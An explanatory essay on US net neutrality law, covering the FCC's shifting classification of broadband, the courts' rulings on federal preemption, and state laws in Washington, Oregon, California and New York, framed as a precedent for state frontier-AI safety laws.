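# State technology rules after federal withdrawal: what net neutrality suggests for frontier-AI safety laws

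## Net neutrality, the federal repeal, and preemption

Net neutrality is the rule that companies selling internet access may not block, slow or favour lawful traffic according to its content or source. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, adopted a strong version of the rule in 2015 and repealed it in 2018. California and several other states then adopted their own rules. Broadband companies and the Justice Department sued to stop them, and mostly failed.

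The episode bears on whether states can step in when Washington stops regulating a technology, and whether companies will follow state rules. Those questions now arise for artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the developers of the most powerful AI models, federal officials oppose those laws, and Congress has enacted nothing that covers the same ground. In *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, Spiwak uses the net neutrality cases to explain why the FCC would probably fail if it tried to strike down state AI laws itself. Spiwak, a telecommunications lawyer who heads the Phoenix Center, a policy institute, wants a single national framework for AI, so his conclusion goes against his own policy preference.

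### Four things a broadband provider might do

Blocking means refusing to carry some lawful traffic at all. In *Verizon v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, gave the hypothetical example of Comcast keeping its subscribers off the New York Times website to send more readers to its own news site.

Throttling is slowing or degrading particular traffic. In 2008, for example, the FCC found that Comcast had impaired its customers' peer-to-peer applications, which let users exchange files directly with each other.

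Paid prioritization means taking money to carry some traffic ahead of the rest. For example, Google might pay an internet provider for priority, leaving people who use Bing with a worse connection. According to the FCC's *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015), Verizon told the judges in its 2014 case that it would be exploring such deals with content companies if not for the FCC's rules at the time. A decade later, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon were testing 5G "fast lanes" for selected apps, according to Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024).

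Zero-rating, which exempts some services from a customer's data cap, is subtler. Suppose a phone plan includes ten gigabytes a month, and the provider's own video app does not count towards that limit but a rival's does. The provider has slowed nothing down, but a customer close to the limit will probably watch the provider's videos. The FCC's three flat bans of 2015 did not mention zero-rating, and some states later went further than the FCC had.

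### Why the classification matters

Whether the FCC can forbid any of this depends on a distinction Congress wrote into the Communications Act in 1996, between "telecommunications services" and "information services". A telecommunications service carries information the customer chooses between points the customer chooses, without changing it. Companies that sell one are common carriers under Title II of the Act, so they must serve customers on reasonable request, charge just and reasonable rates, and not discriminate unreasonably. An information service offers the ability to generate, store, process or retrieve information by way of telecommunications. It falls under Title I, which gives the FCC little power. Under the Act, the FCC may treat a company as a common carrier only to the extent that the company provides telecommunications services.

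Broadband fits both descriptions reasonably well. A household pays its provider to carry data to and from Netflix, which sounds like transmission, but it also buys the ability to retrieve films stored on Netflix's computers, which sounds like an information service.

The FCC classified cable internet under Title I in 2002, and the Supreme Court upheld that choice in *Brand X* (2005) without saying it was the only possible one. The D.C. Circuit then ruled twice against the agency's attempts to enforce openness. In 2010 it threw out an order against Comcast because the FCC could point to no statute that authorized it. The FCC responded with general rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination. In *Verizon* (2014), the court accepted the agency's reasoning that an open network encourages new online services, which raise demand for broadband, which in turn pays for better networks.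 But it struck down the rules because they imposed common carriage, a duty to carry everyone's traffic on equal terms, on providers the FCC had itself placed outside that category. It upheld only the requirement that providers disclose their practices. After 2014, the FCC therefore had to put broadband under Title II if it wanted to require equal treatment of traffic.

### Rules in 2015, repeal in 2018, rules again in 2024

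The FCC did so the following year, when its 2015 order moved broadband into Title II and banned blocking, throttling and paid prioritization. Providers could defend blocking or throttling as "reasonable network management", such as dealing with congestion, but not paid prioritization, which the FCC regarded as a business practice with no engineering purpose. A catch-all rule forbade providers to interfere unreasonably in other ways with what users could reach or with the ability of websites and apps to reach them. To answer the complaint that it was turning the internet into a public utility, the agency declined to apply 27 provisions of Title II and more than 700 of its own regulations, and said it did not intend to set prices. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in full in 2016.

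A new president brought a new majority to the FCC. The agency's *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018), adopted in December 2017, returned broadband to Title I and dropped both the bans and the catch-all, but kept a disclosure rule. FCC rules now allowed a provider to throttle a competitor's video service as long as it disclosed the practice. The agency left any abuse to antitrust law and to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency. The D.C. Circuit upheld this reclassification too, in 2019.

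The FCC's main policy argument for the repeal was that Title II discouraged companies from investing in networks. The evidence for that has not held up well. A much-debated study by George Ford, an economist who publishes through Spiwak's Phoenix Center, had found a 22 percent fall in telecommunications investment after the FCC first raised the prospect of Title II. The government later revised the underlying data. When FCC staff reran Ford's model on the corrected figures, the fall shrank to 6.2 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Once they removed a comparison industry they thought unsuitable, it was 2.7 percent, which could easily have come from chance. The staff were not neutral, since their agency was about to restore the rules. But Ford did not dispute the revision or its effect on his original model. He responded with new analyses, which the agency also rejected. A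 separate study of 32 wealthy countries associated net neutrality rules with 45 percent less investment in fibre. The FCC discounted it, mainly because Japan and South Korea had adopted such rules early and had already built so much fibre that their growth was bound to slow. The agency concluded that the research did not settle the matter in either direction, which seems fair.

That review of the evidence appeared in the FCC's *Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet; Restoring Internet Freedom* (2024), which a Democratic majority adopted that April. The order returned broadband to Title II, restored the three bans and the catch-all, and added a requirement that providers disclose any zero-rating. The FCC also justified the change on national security grounds. It had revoked the licences of several Chinese state-controlled carriers to provide telephone service in the United States, but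 it could not stop the same companies from selling internet access while broadband was classified under Title I.

### The Sixth Circuit's ruling

Industry groups sued in several courts, and the panel that assigns such cases sent them all to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. That court suspended the 2024 order that August and set it aside on 2 January 2025 in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), which lawyers usually call *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*.

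The FCC argued that a broadband provider only carries data, and that the information services are Netflix, Google and the other businesses its customers reach. Judge Richard Griffin, writing for a three-judge panel, disagreed based on the wording of the Act. Congress had defined an information service as the "offering of a capability" to do various things with information, including retrieving it. A provider therefore qualifies if its customers can retrieve what others have stored, which is plainly what they pay for, even if the provider stores and processes nothing itself. Griffin also cited other parts of the 1996 legislation, in which Congress described a service that provides internet access as a type of information service and declared a policy of keeping the internet free of federal and state regulation.

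The FCC raised an obvious objection to this reading. A telephone also lets people retrieve information, from a friend or from a company's call menu, yet telephone service is the standard example of telecommunications. Griffin replied that "information" in the Act means something recorded, such as data on a server, while a telephone company only transmits what a speaker creates during the call. He added that extras like voicemail do not change what the basic service is. The strength of this reply depends on how broadly one reads the word "capability", since a generous reading would cover almost anything attached to a network. The court considered mobile broadband under a separate provision and reached the same result.

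The Sixth Circuit's method matters more for the future than its reading of the Act. For forty years courts had followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge of it. That allowed the D.C. Circuit to accept both Title II in 2016 and Title I in 2019 as permissible readings. In June 2024, two months after the FCC adopted its new order, the Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading of a statute for themselves. The Sixth Circuit was the first court to do that for broadband, as legislative attorney Chris Linebaugh pointed out in the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025). Because a statute has only one best reading, a future FCC that wants to restore net neutrality would have to persuade a court that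 the Sixth Circuit misread the Act, and could no longer just explain why it had changed its mind.

Restoring the federal rules would be difficult but not impossible. Other appeals courts are free to disagree with the Sixth Circuit, and challenges to a new order could be assigned to a different court. The Supreme Court has never decided how to classify broadband without deferring to the agency, and it will not do so in this case. The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case in March 2025, and the public interest groups on the losing side announced that August that they would not appeal, though they still called the ruling "spectacularly wrong", according to Law360's *In re MCP No. 185* page. Spiwak notes that the court left open whether section 706 of the 1996 Act, on encouraging broadband deployment, independently gives the FCC regulatory power. Even if it does, that would not help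 much here, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Verizon* that the FCC cannot use that section to impose common-carrier duties on an information service. Congress could settle the matter by amending the Act, and members have introduced bills to do so for years.

Until one of those things happens, broadband stays in Title I whichever party runs the FCC. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that favours net neutrality, complains in *After the Sixth Circuit, What’s Next for Broadband Oversight?* that the court stripped the agency of most of its jurisdiction over broadband. That loss helps the states, because an agency's power to displace their laws is tied to its power to regulate.

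### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) describes the three forms the Supreme Court recognizes. A hypothetical statute on electric scooters can illustrate all three.

In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws must give way. For example, if the scooter statute expressly forbids states to limit the power of scooter motors, a state law that limits it is void.

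In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that judges conclude it left no room for the states. Suppose the scooter statute never mentions state law but gives a federal agency detailed control over the design, testing, sale and repair of every scooter. A state law requiring a yearly brake inspection could then be preempted even though it contradicts no federal rule.

Conflict preemption covers state laws that clash with federal ones in either of two ways. The first is when no one can obey both laws, as when a federal rule requires scooters to beep in reverse and a state forbids them to beep. The second, which is less clear-cut, is when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Suppose Congress deliberately lets manufacturers choose between two types of battery to learn which is safer, and a state bans one of them. A manufacturer can comply with both laws by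 using the other battery, but the ban still obstructs Congress's purpose.

Courts decide express preemption largely by reading the text. Field and obstacle arguments require judges to infer what Congress wanted from what it did, and the broadband companies relied on such arguments when they sued California. An agency's regulations can displace state law just as a statute can, but only if the agency stays within the powers Congress gave it. Linebaugh and Holmes's *Stepping In*, a longer Congressional Research Service report on the FCC, lists further limits: clauses in the Communications Act that protect state authority, and the presumptions courts use to preserve the usual balance between federal and state power.

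### What the FCC claimed over the states in 2018

The commissioners who repealed the federal rules expected states to replace them, and tried to prevent this in the same order. They declared void any state or local measure that would in effect impose a rule the FCC had repealed or decided not to adopt, or that would set "more stringent requirements" for any aspect of broadband the order addressed. This covered state rules on blocking and throttling, as well as disclosure requirements inconsistent with the federal disclosure rule. The FCC left states their general laws on matters such as fraud, taxation and ordinary commercial dealings, provided that they did not use them to interfere with federal aims.

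The FCC could not cite a statute that expressly barred states from regulating broadband, so it relied on other arguments for its power to preempt them. Its main argument was that data constantly crosses state lines, often in response to a single click, and providers cannot apply one set of rules to traffic that stays within a state and another to traffic that leaves it. Any state rule, it reasoned, would therefore govern interstate communication, which falls under federal jurisdiction. The FCC also cited a long-standing federal policy of leaving information services unregulated, which it said Congress had endorsed in 1996. Finally, it noted that when it decides not to enforce a Title II provision against a telephone company, the Act bars states from enforcing that provision. The agency thought it would be odd if states had more freedom where Title II did not apply at all.

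The FCC claimed the power to override state net neutrality rules both when it adopted federal rules and when it repealed them. In 2015 it promised to preempt state rules inconsistent with its own, and in 2024 it asserted the same power, although it saw "no reason at this time to preempt" California's law, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC’s Net Neutrality Rules Come With a Few Tweaks* reported. It made both of those claims under Title II, which gave it broad powers over broadband. In 2018 it was giving up those powers. The commissioners kept only a disclosure rule, explaining that "we lack authority to adopt conduct rules", and the same order forbade the states to adopt any. The D.C. Circuit threw out that blanket prohibition in 2019.

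## The rules states adopted after the repeal

Washington, Oregon and California had passed net neutrality laws, and several governors had issued orders, by the time the D.C. Circuit threw out the FCC's prohibition on state rules in 2019. The Congressional Research Service also counts Colorado, Maine, New Jersey and Vermont among the states with some form of net neutrality requirement. These measures place similar obligations on broadband providers but rest on different legal powers. The power a state uses affects how many customers its measure protects and how easily the industry can challenge it in court.

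The most ambitious option is direct regulation, in which the legislature forbids certain conduct towards anyone who buys internet access in the state and the attorney general sues violators. This protects every household, but it is what the FCC tried to prohibit in 2018, so providers can claim that federal law preempts it. A state can instead refuse to buy internet service from companies that block or throttle traffic. Courts generally let a state choose its suppliers as a private buyer would, which gives contract conditions some protection from preemption, though a provider that does not want government business can ignore them. A governor can impose similar conditions by executive order without a vote in the legislature, but the order binds only state agencies and the next governor can withdraw it.

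### Washington: direct regulation

Washington Governor Jay Inslee signed the first state net neutrality law in March 2018, as Engadget's *Washington is the first state to pass its own net neutrality law* reported. The bill had passed the state House by 93 votes to 5 and the Senate by 35 to 14, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report SHB 2282* (2018). Legislators tied the law's start to the federal repeal, and both took effect on 11 June 2018, so customers in Washington went from federal to state protection without a gap.

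Washington's law, codified as *RCW 19.385.020*, bans blocking, throttling and paid prioritization in nearly the FCC's words and requires providers to disclose their practices. It specifies that charging different prices for ten-megabit and fifty-megabit packages is not paid prioritization. Legislators left out the FCC's catch-all rule and did not mention zero-rating. A phone company that exempted its own video app from customers' data caps would therefore probably break none of the three bans, and no broader standard would apply. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, through the state's Consumer Protection Act.

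### Oregon: conditions on state contracts

Oregon's governor signed *HB 4155* (2018) on 9 April 2018, and its restrictions began on 1 January 2019. The law bars state and local bodies from buying internet access from a provider that blocks, throttles, engages in paid prioritization, or unreasonably interferes with users or websites. It does not regulate how providers treat private customers. Jennifer Williamson, the House majority leader behind the net neutrality language, said she had worded it carefully to avoid regulating providers directly, according to Public News Service's *Bill Seeks Net Neutrality for Oregon Vendors* (2018). *Oregon approves its own net neutrality revival*, on the blog of the consultant Tellus Venture Associates, described the law as more modest than Washington's but more likely to survive in court.

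The exceptions reflect public bodies' need for the service they are buying. A public body may keep using a company that is the only fixed provider in its area, since otherwise a rural school could lose its connection. The Public Utility Commission, the state regulator, can approve paid prioritization that serves a significant public interest. It also decides what counts as reasonable network management, and it can make a company eligible for contracts again once the company certifies that it has stopped the prohibited conduct. Contracts from before 2019 were exempt until renewal.

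Oregon's law disqualifies providers that engage in the listed practices, and does not limit this to service in Oregon or service sold to the government. Under a literal reading, a company that sold priority to a video service in Ohio could lose its contract with the city of Portland. That breadth gives Oregon more leverage over providers, but it weakens the argument that the state is only acting as a customer. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred repeat violators of federal labour law from state contracts, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that federal law already policed. Oregon could reply that no federal rule now governs the conduct it is penalizing.

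Vermont adopted a contract rule of its own in 2018, and Colorado and Maine attached net neutrality conditions to state funding in 2019. Governors had moved faster, beginning with Steve Bullock of Montana, who signed the first executive order in January 2018, six weeks before Washington's law. His order applied to state contracts for internet service from that July. The governors of New York, New Jersey, Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont issued similar orders within a few months. Trade associations challenged this purchasing approach in court, suing Vermont in October 2018 over both its order and its statute.

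### California: SB 822, provision by provision

Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 822 on 30 September 2018, although litigation delayed enforcement until 2021. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block the law. The Congressional Research Service noted that the judges described it as essentially codifying the FCC's 2015 rules. That is accurate for the core of the law, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 822* (2018) differs from the FCC's *Final Rules* (2015) in several places, usually by being stricter. Both cover home and mobile connections, though SB 822 protects only customers in California.

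California's ban on blocking follows the FCC's, but its exception for reasonable network management is narrower. A management practice must be as "application-agnostic" as possible, meaning that it should avoid singling out particular apps or types of traffic. If a neighbourhood's network is congested every evening, a provider that slows all its heaviest users equally has a better defence than one that slows only video. The FCC's definition had no such condition, though the agency said that application-agnostic practices were unlikely to break its catch-all rule.

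Like the FCC, California bans throttling, or slowing particular traffic, but its definition also covers treating some traffic better. Suppose a phone company speeds up three popular games that it does not own and whose makers pay it nothing. This isn't paid prioritization, because the company receives no payment and favors no affiliate, and it hasn't slowed anyone down in the ordinary sense. Under SB 822 it is still throttling unless the company can justify it as network management. Under the text of the 2015 rules, a complaint would probably have had to rely on the catch-all. The California clause is therefore directly relevant to the 5G "fast lanes" that phone companies later tested.

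California's SB 822 and the repealed FCC rules define paid prioritization in nearly the same way. The FCC could waive its ban if a company showed that a deal would bring a significant public benefit without harming the openness of the internet. SB 822 has no waiver provision, so a California provider cannot seek an exception even for a sympathetic case such as priority for remote surgery.

**Charges to websites.** SB 822 separately bars providers from demanding payment from a website or app for delivering its traffic to customers, or for not blocking or degrading it. The federal rules had no separate clause on this, so a website facing such a charge would have had to argue that it amounted to blocking or violated the catch-all.

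California copied the FCC's catch-all general-conduct rule almost word for word but left out the guidance that came with it. The FCC said in its 2015 order that it would weigh a practice's effects on competition, consumers, innovation and free expression, among other things. SB 822 lists no factors, so judges must decide what "unreasonably" means in the rule, and they may well borrow the FCC's list.

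**Interconnection.** A provider's network connects to the networks that carry traffic from companies such as Netflix and Google. If the provider lets those connections become congested, its customers get poor video even if it treats all traffic alike within its own network. This had happened during disputes between Netflix and several large providers. The FCC chose not to apply its 2015 rules to these connections because it had little experience with them and had heard conflicting accounts of who was to blame. Instead, it offered to hear complaints case by case under Title II. California forbids any traffic-exchange practice or agreement that has the purpose or effect of evading its other bans, but allows ordinary agreements. A provider that cannot charge Netflix for reaching its customers therefore probably cannot withhold capacity at the connection until Netflix pays.

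**Services that share the line.** Internet providers also sell other services over the same connection, such as a cable company's own telephone service. The FCC said it would step in if a company used such services to get around the rules. California bans these services if their purpose or effect is to get around the rules, or if they make the customer's internet access perform worse.

**Zero-rating**, the practice of exempting some apps from data caps, is the largest difference. In 2015 the FCC heard arguments that it saved customers money and that it favoured the richest companies, and decided to judge each plan separately under the catch-all. According to the digital rights group EFF, the agency later found that AT&T's and Verizon's plans appeared to break the 2015 order, but the new FCC chairman dropped the matter soon after taking over in 2017.

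SB 822 replaces that case-by-case judgment with two flat bans. A provider may not zero-rate an app in return for payment from a third party, and it may not zero-rate part of a category while leaving out the rest. A plan that exempts Spotify but not other music services is illegal even if Spotify pays nothing. A plan that exempts all music services without payment avoids both bans but could still be challenged under the catch-all. The law explicitly protects only exemptions that apply to all types of traffic, such as free data after midnight, and only if no third party pays for them.

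The federal disclosure rule was stricter than California's. Both texts require internet providers to publish accurate information about network management, performance and commercial terms. In 2015 the FCC added specific items, including promotional prices, extra fees, data caps and lost data packets, but California enacted only the general duty.

**Enforcement.** The FCC could investigate, rule on complaints, issue advisory opinions to companies unsure about a plan, and ask outside engineers for advice. SB 822 makes the listed practices unlawful and voids any contract term in which customers waive its protections, but it does not name an enforcer. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, an early draft gave the job to the attorney general. The draft also included contract and grant conditions like those of other states, but the legislature dropped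 them. In practice the attorney general enforces the law, and the industry sued him to block it. California has stricter rules than the FCC had, but no specialist agency to interpret them.

### New York: a price instead of a conduct rule

Most of SB 822 and all of Washington's law restored rules the FCC had repealed. In April 2021, New York's legislature passed the Affordable Broadband Act, which set a price for broadband, something the federal rules had never done.

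The New York State Senate's *Broadband service for low-income consumers* (2023) requires home internet providers to offer low-income households a connection of at least 25 megabits per second (Mbps) for no more than $15 a month, including taxes and equipment rental. A provider that offers at least 200 Mbps for no more than $20 a month also complies. Households qualify through programmes such as Medicaid, food assistance or free school lunches. Providers may raise the $15 price only once every five years, by no more than inflation or 2 percent a year, whichever is lower, so the first increase could take it to about $16.50. The state regulator can exempt companies serving 20,000 households or fewer if it finds that complying would do them unreasonable financial harm. The attorney general can seek court orders, refunds and penalties of up to $1,000 per violation.

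The FCC had declined to set prices even in 2015, so New York could not claim to be restoring a protection its residents had lost in 2018.

Whether New York may regulate broadband prices depends on why states may act at all. New York would have no case if states could only take over rules that a federal agency had abandoned. But if states may act because the agency has no power over the subject, and therefore cannot keep them out of it, New York is as free to act as California. Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), a law firm, warned that states might still lack the power to regulate prices even after California's win in the Ninth Circuit. The warning had some support, since a federal district court had blocked New York's law in June 2021. But an appeals court upheld the law in April 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene (Community Networks, *New York Affordable Broadband Act*, 2025).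 The law took effect on 15 January 2025 (Casper, 2025).

The distinction between restoring and adding a rule still matters somewhat in practice. A legislature that restores a rule can point to the years when companies operated under it and to the record an expert agency compiled to justify it. A legislature that adds a rule has to make the case itself and cannot be sure what compliance will cost. SB 822's clauses on zero-rating and interconnection add rules. The state frontier-AI laws do too, because no federal agency had ever required AI developers to publish safety frameworks.

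California has also added protections outside SB 822. In *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, van Schewick (2026), a Stanford law professor and leading advocate of SB 822, describes how Verizon severely slowed a fire crew's mobile connection during the 2018 Mendocino Complex wildfire. Verizon would not restore full speed until the county bought a more expensive plan. A ban on throttling by content would probably not have helped, because Verizon slowed the connection based on how much data the crew used. In 2019, the legislature passed a separate law that forbids mobile providers from throttling first responders during emergencies. The state utility regulator also required Verizon to offer a $20 plan for low-income customers as a condition of approving its purchase of Frontier, another broadband company.

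New York's experience suggests that a price rule is harder to enforce than a ban. In November 2026 T-Mobile agreed to improve its low-income plans after an investigation by the state attorney general (Gonella 2026, *T-Mobile slowed Internet to a crawl for NY low-income users, AG says*). The company offered a plan at the legal price, but only 15 households in the state had enrolled. The attorney general's office found that T-Mobile had coded its website to keep the plans out of search results, although the law requires providers to promote them. The company also cut speeds by more than 97 percent, to 650 kilobits per second, after 50 gigabytes in a month, which a typical user would reach in about four days.

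### Federal money and the states' power to enforce

The states still have these laws, but a federal funding program now threatens their ability to enforce them. Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021, with about $42 billion to bring high-speed internet to places without it. In November 2025 the Trump administration changed the terms. Johnson (2026) reports in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* that states that take the money must stop enforcing net neutrality rules and any rules that affect the price of broadband. These terms cover both SB 822 and the kind of law New York passed.

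Van Schewick explains that the clause, known as Condition 50, would bar California for fourteen years from enforcing these laws against any provider that receives BEAD money. The exemption would cover all of that provider's broadband service in the state, including mobile, not just the homes the grant pays to connect. California would also have to write a promise not to enforce the laws into its contract with each funded provider, which would give the companies their own right to block enforcement. Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon's satellite service and Starlink are due to receive about 69 percent of the state's award, so the clause would exempt most of the companies that SB 822 was meant to restrain.

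On 3 November 2026 California accepted the award of $1.42 billion for about 270,000 homes and businesses but disputed the condition. Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* reported that the state told the federal agency it does not believe it has to stop enforcing its consumer protection laws, including net neutrality. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that consumer advocates had urged the governor not to take the money on these terms. Van Schewick wanted the state to challenge the condition in court before signing.

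Johnson reports that California was the last state to accept BEAD money, so Washington, Oregon and New York have taken it too. If the condition is valid, Washington's attorney general cannot enforce the 2018 law against a funded provider. Oregon may be less constrained, because it can argue that declining to buy from a company differs from enforcing a rule against it.

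## Can an agency that gives up authority still block state law?

Most of the litigation over the state laws has been about whether the FCC could give up its own power over net neutrality and still forbid the states to act. Three federal appeals courts have decided that it could not: the D.C. Circuit in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the Ninth Circuit in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) and the Second Circuit in *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024). But the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from Arkansas to North Dakota, had already sided with the industry in two cases about internet telephone service. One of the three judges in *Mozilla* also wrote a long dissent that is hard to dismiss.

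### The argument in four steps

The argument that won runs as follows.

1. A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it.
2. Overriding a state law is a use of power. An agency can therefore do it only on a subject that Congress lets it regulate, or where Congress has separately authorized it to override the states.
3. Title I gives the FCC no power to impose net neutrality rules, and the FCC chose to put broadband under Title I.
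4. So the FCC cannot stop a state from imposing such rules.

Both sides agreed that agencies get their powers from Congress, and the FCC conceded that it could no longer adopt such rules itself. The states argued that an agency that cannot write a rule on a subject cannot forbid others to write one. The FCC and the industry replied that leaving a market alone is also a federal policy, and that federal policy overrides state policy.

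Each side relied on a Supreme Court case. The states cited *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), which concerned depreciation, the rate at which a telephone company writes off the cost of its equipment. Depreciation affects what customers pay. The FCC had adopted new depreciation methods and told state regulators to use them when setting local rates, because it thought this would promote competition. But the Communications Act reserves local service to the states, and the Court held that the FCC could not override state regulators on a subject Congress had kept from it. If an agency could do so whenever it thought this would help federal policy, it would be expanding its own powers.

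The industry preferred the precedent of *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978). Congress had authorized the Secretary of Transportation to limit the size and speed of oil tankers in Puget Sound. The Secretary did not ban large tankers, but Washington State then banned those above 125,000 tons. The Supreme Court struck down the state's ban, reasoning that the Secretary could have imposed one and had in effect ruled that none was appropriate. A federal decision not to regulate can therefore sometimes displace state law. SB 822 was at risk of preemption if courts treated broadband in 2018 like the tankers, but probably safe if they treated it like local telephone rates.

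### Mozilla: the blanket ban falls

On 1 October 2019, all three judges in *Mozilla* agreed that the FCC could move broadband to Title I, but two of them, Patricia Millett and Robert Wilkins, struck down its ban on state rules.

The FCC's power to block state broadband laws could have come from two sources. The Communications Act gives the agency direct authority over telephone service, radio transmission and cable television, but broadband under Title I is none of these. The Act also gives it ancillary authority, which is the power to do what it reasonably needs to carry out its other duties. The FCC had once used that authority to override state rules on telephone wiring inside buildings, because those rules affected the interstate telephone service it had a duty to oversee. With broadband outside Title II, it had no comparable duty and did not claim one.

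The D.C. Circuit also rejected the arguments the FCC had made in the order itself. It said the difficulty of separating in-state from interstate traffic matters only for deciding where federal authority ends and state authority begins. When the two kinds of traffic can't be separated, courts let the FCC regulate matters the Act would otherwise reserve to the states, but the FCC still needs some regulatory power of its own to do so. The FCC had also cited the 1996 policy of an unregulated internet. The court said that a statement of policy delegates no authority, and noted that the FCC had called the same passage "hortatory" elsewhere in its order.

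The FCC's best argument was a comparison with forbearance, its power to waive Title II provisions in a way that also binds the states. The majority replied that if it was odd for this power to apply only within Title II, the FCC should complain to Congress. The judges explained that Title II gives the agency broad powers over the companies it covers, so it makes sense that Congress also gave federal choices more force against the states there. The FCC could have kept broadband in Title II and applied as little of it as it could justify, but it could not remove broadband from Title II and still use forbearance.

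As a fallback, the FCC asked the court to uphold the ban under ordinary conflict preemption, arguing that state net neutrality laws would conflict with its order. But its lawyer had undercut this position at oral argument by confirming that the ban went further than conflict preemption does. The judges added that whether a state law conflicts with federal policy depends on the particular law and its effects, and they had no particular law before them. They wrote that the FCC could invoke conflict preemption later if it showed how a state practice actually undermined the 2018 order.

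So *Mozilla* removed the blanket ban without approving SB 822 or any other state law. Arnold & Porter's *FCC Internet Deregulation Survives Court Challenge* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, quotes a Democratic FCC commissioner who called the ruling a validation of the states that had acted. The Benton Institute's *Conflict Preemption of State Net Neutrality Efforts After Mozilla* summarizes a commentary that called the ruling a sweeping victory for the FCC. Both readings had some basis, because the FCC kept its repeal but lost the blanket ban it had used to impose that repeal on the states.

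### Judge Williams's objection

The third judge, Stephen Williams, thought his colleagues had upheld the repeal and then made it meaningless. His dissent began with *Brand X*, where the Supreme Court had left the classification to the FCC. On this view, Congress had let the agency choose between heavy regulation and almost none. Williams asked what Congress would have expected to follow if the agency chose almost none. Federal regulation might simply end, leaving each state to do as it liked, or the country might get a national market governed mainly by competition. He could not believe that a rational Congress had wanted the first outcome.

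Williams's main evidence was forbearance, the FCC's power to waive provisions of Title II. Under Title II, the FCC can regulate heavily, moderately or lightly, and as it relaxes federal law the states have to relax with it. On the majority's reading, the agency loses this power over the states once it concludes that the market needs no Title II regulation at all. It also could not get the same result by keeping broadband in Title II and waiving everything. To waive a provision, the FCC must find that customers do not need it for their protection and that rates will stay reasonable without it. The FCC would find it difficult to show this for every important provision while also explaining why broadband belongs in Title II. Williams noted that the committee that presented the 1996 Act to Congress had promised a policy framework both deregulatory and national, and wrote that under *Mozilla*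 the FCC could have only one of the two.

He also argued that the FCC had not given anything up. It could have applied Title II to broadband the day before it adopted the order, and it could start proceedings to return to Title II the day after. To him this looked like the tanker case, in which an official had a power and decided not to use it for now. The FCC did return to Title II in its 2024 order, which supported his argument on the facts.

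Williams also argued that a provider that must follow California's rules for any of its traffic will in practice have to follow them for all of it, so the strictest state ends up regulating everyone. Companies' behaviour since 2021 offers some evidence of how far this has happened. In the closing passage, reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that the FCC may choose Title I, "but if it does, its choice will be meaningless."

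Williams gives the better account of what a sensible legislature might want, but his argument is weaker on what Congress enacted. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it expressly barred the states from regulating fares. Williams cited this example to show that Congress can protect a free market from the states, but it also shows that Congress can write such a bar into a statute when it wants one. The majority added that the power to choose between two regimes does not include the power to combine the convenient parts of each. It also refused to consider his theory as a ground for upholding the ban because, as *Administrative Law Recent Case* in the *Harvard Law Review* points out, the FCC had never made the argument.

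Two later rulings have weakened the dissent considerably. Williams inferred a delegation of power from an ambiguous word, "offer", and *Loper Bright* ended that kind of inference. The Sixth Circuit then held that the Act itself puts broadband in Title I. If that is right, the FCC never had the choice that Williams wanted to protect, and it has no unused Title II power over broadband.

### Internet telephony and the policy of nonregulation

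Williams did have some support from the Eighth Circuit. Internet telephone service carries calls as data, and regulators disagreed for years about whether it was telephone service. Minnesota's utility regulator treated it as such. When the FCC overrode the state's attempt to regulate one such company, Vonage, the Eighth Circuit upheld the FCC in *Minnesota Public Utilities Commission v. FCC* (2007). Minnesota then tried to apply its telephone rules to the cable company Charter, and lost again in *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018). The court classified Charter's service as an information service and held that state regulation of it "conflicts with the federal policy of nonregulation", as quoted in the Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services*.

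The 2007 case supports this theory less than the Federalist Society suggests by treating both rulings as holdings for it. The D.C. Circuit observed that the Eighth Circuit had reviewed only whether the FCC acted reasonably in finding that nobody could separate in-state from interstate calls and in finding a clash with federal policy. The questions it listed did not include whether Congress had given the FCC the power to override Minnesota, and even Williams conceded that this had not been formally at issue.

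*Lange* is harder to explain away. The court held that federal policy alone was enough to displace the state's rules, without deferring to an FCC order about Charter. Broadband is also an information service, so the same reasoning would preempt SB 822. The ruling's weakness is that the court relied largely on the 2007 decision for the policy's legal force, and that decision had not examined where the force came from.

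On 21 October 2019, three weeks after *Mozilla*, the Supreme Court declined Minnesota's request to review *Lange*. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed that the Court should not take the case, but he questioned the Eighth Circuit's theory and said the Court should consider it in a suitable one. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal "Laws", and Thomas doubted that an agency's policy, least of all a policy of doing nothing, is a law. He reasoned that nobody enacted the policy and that it probably is not a final agency decision of the kind people can challenge in court. In his view, enforcing it anyway would let the executive branch make law by failing to act, and judges would have to work out the policy from the facts of federal inactivity.

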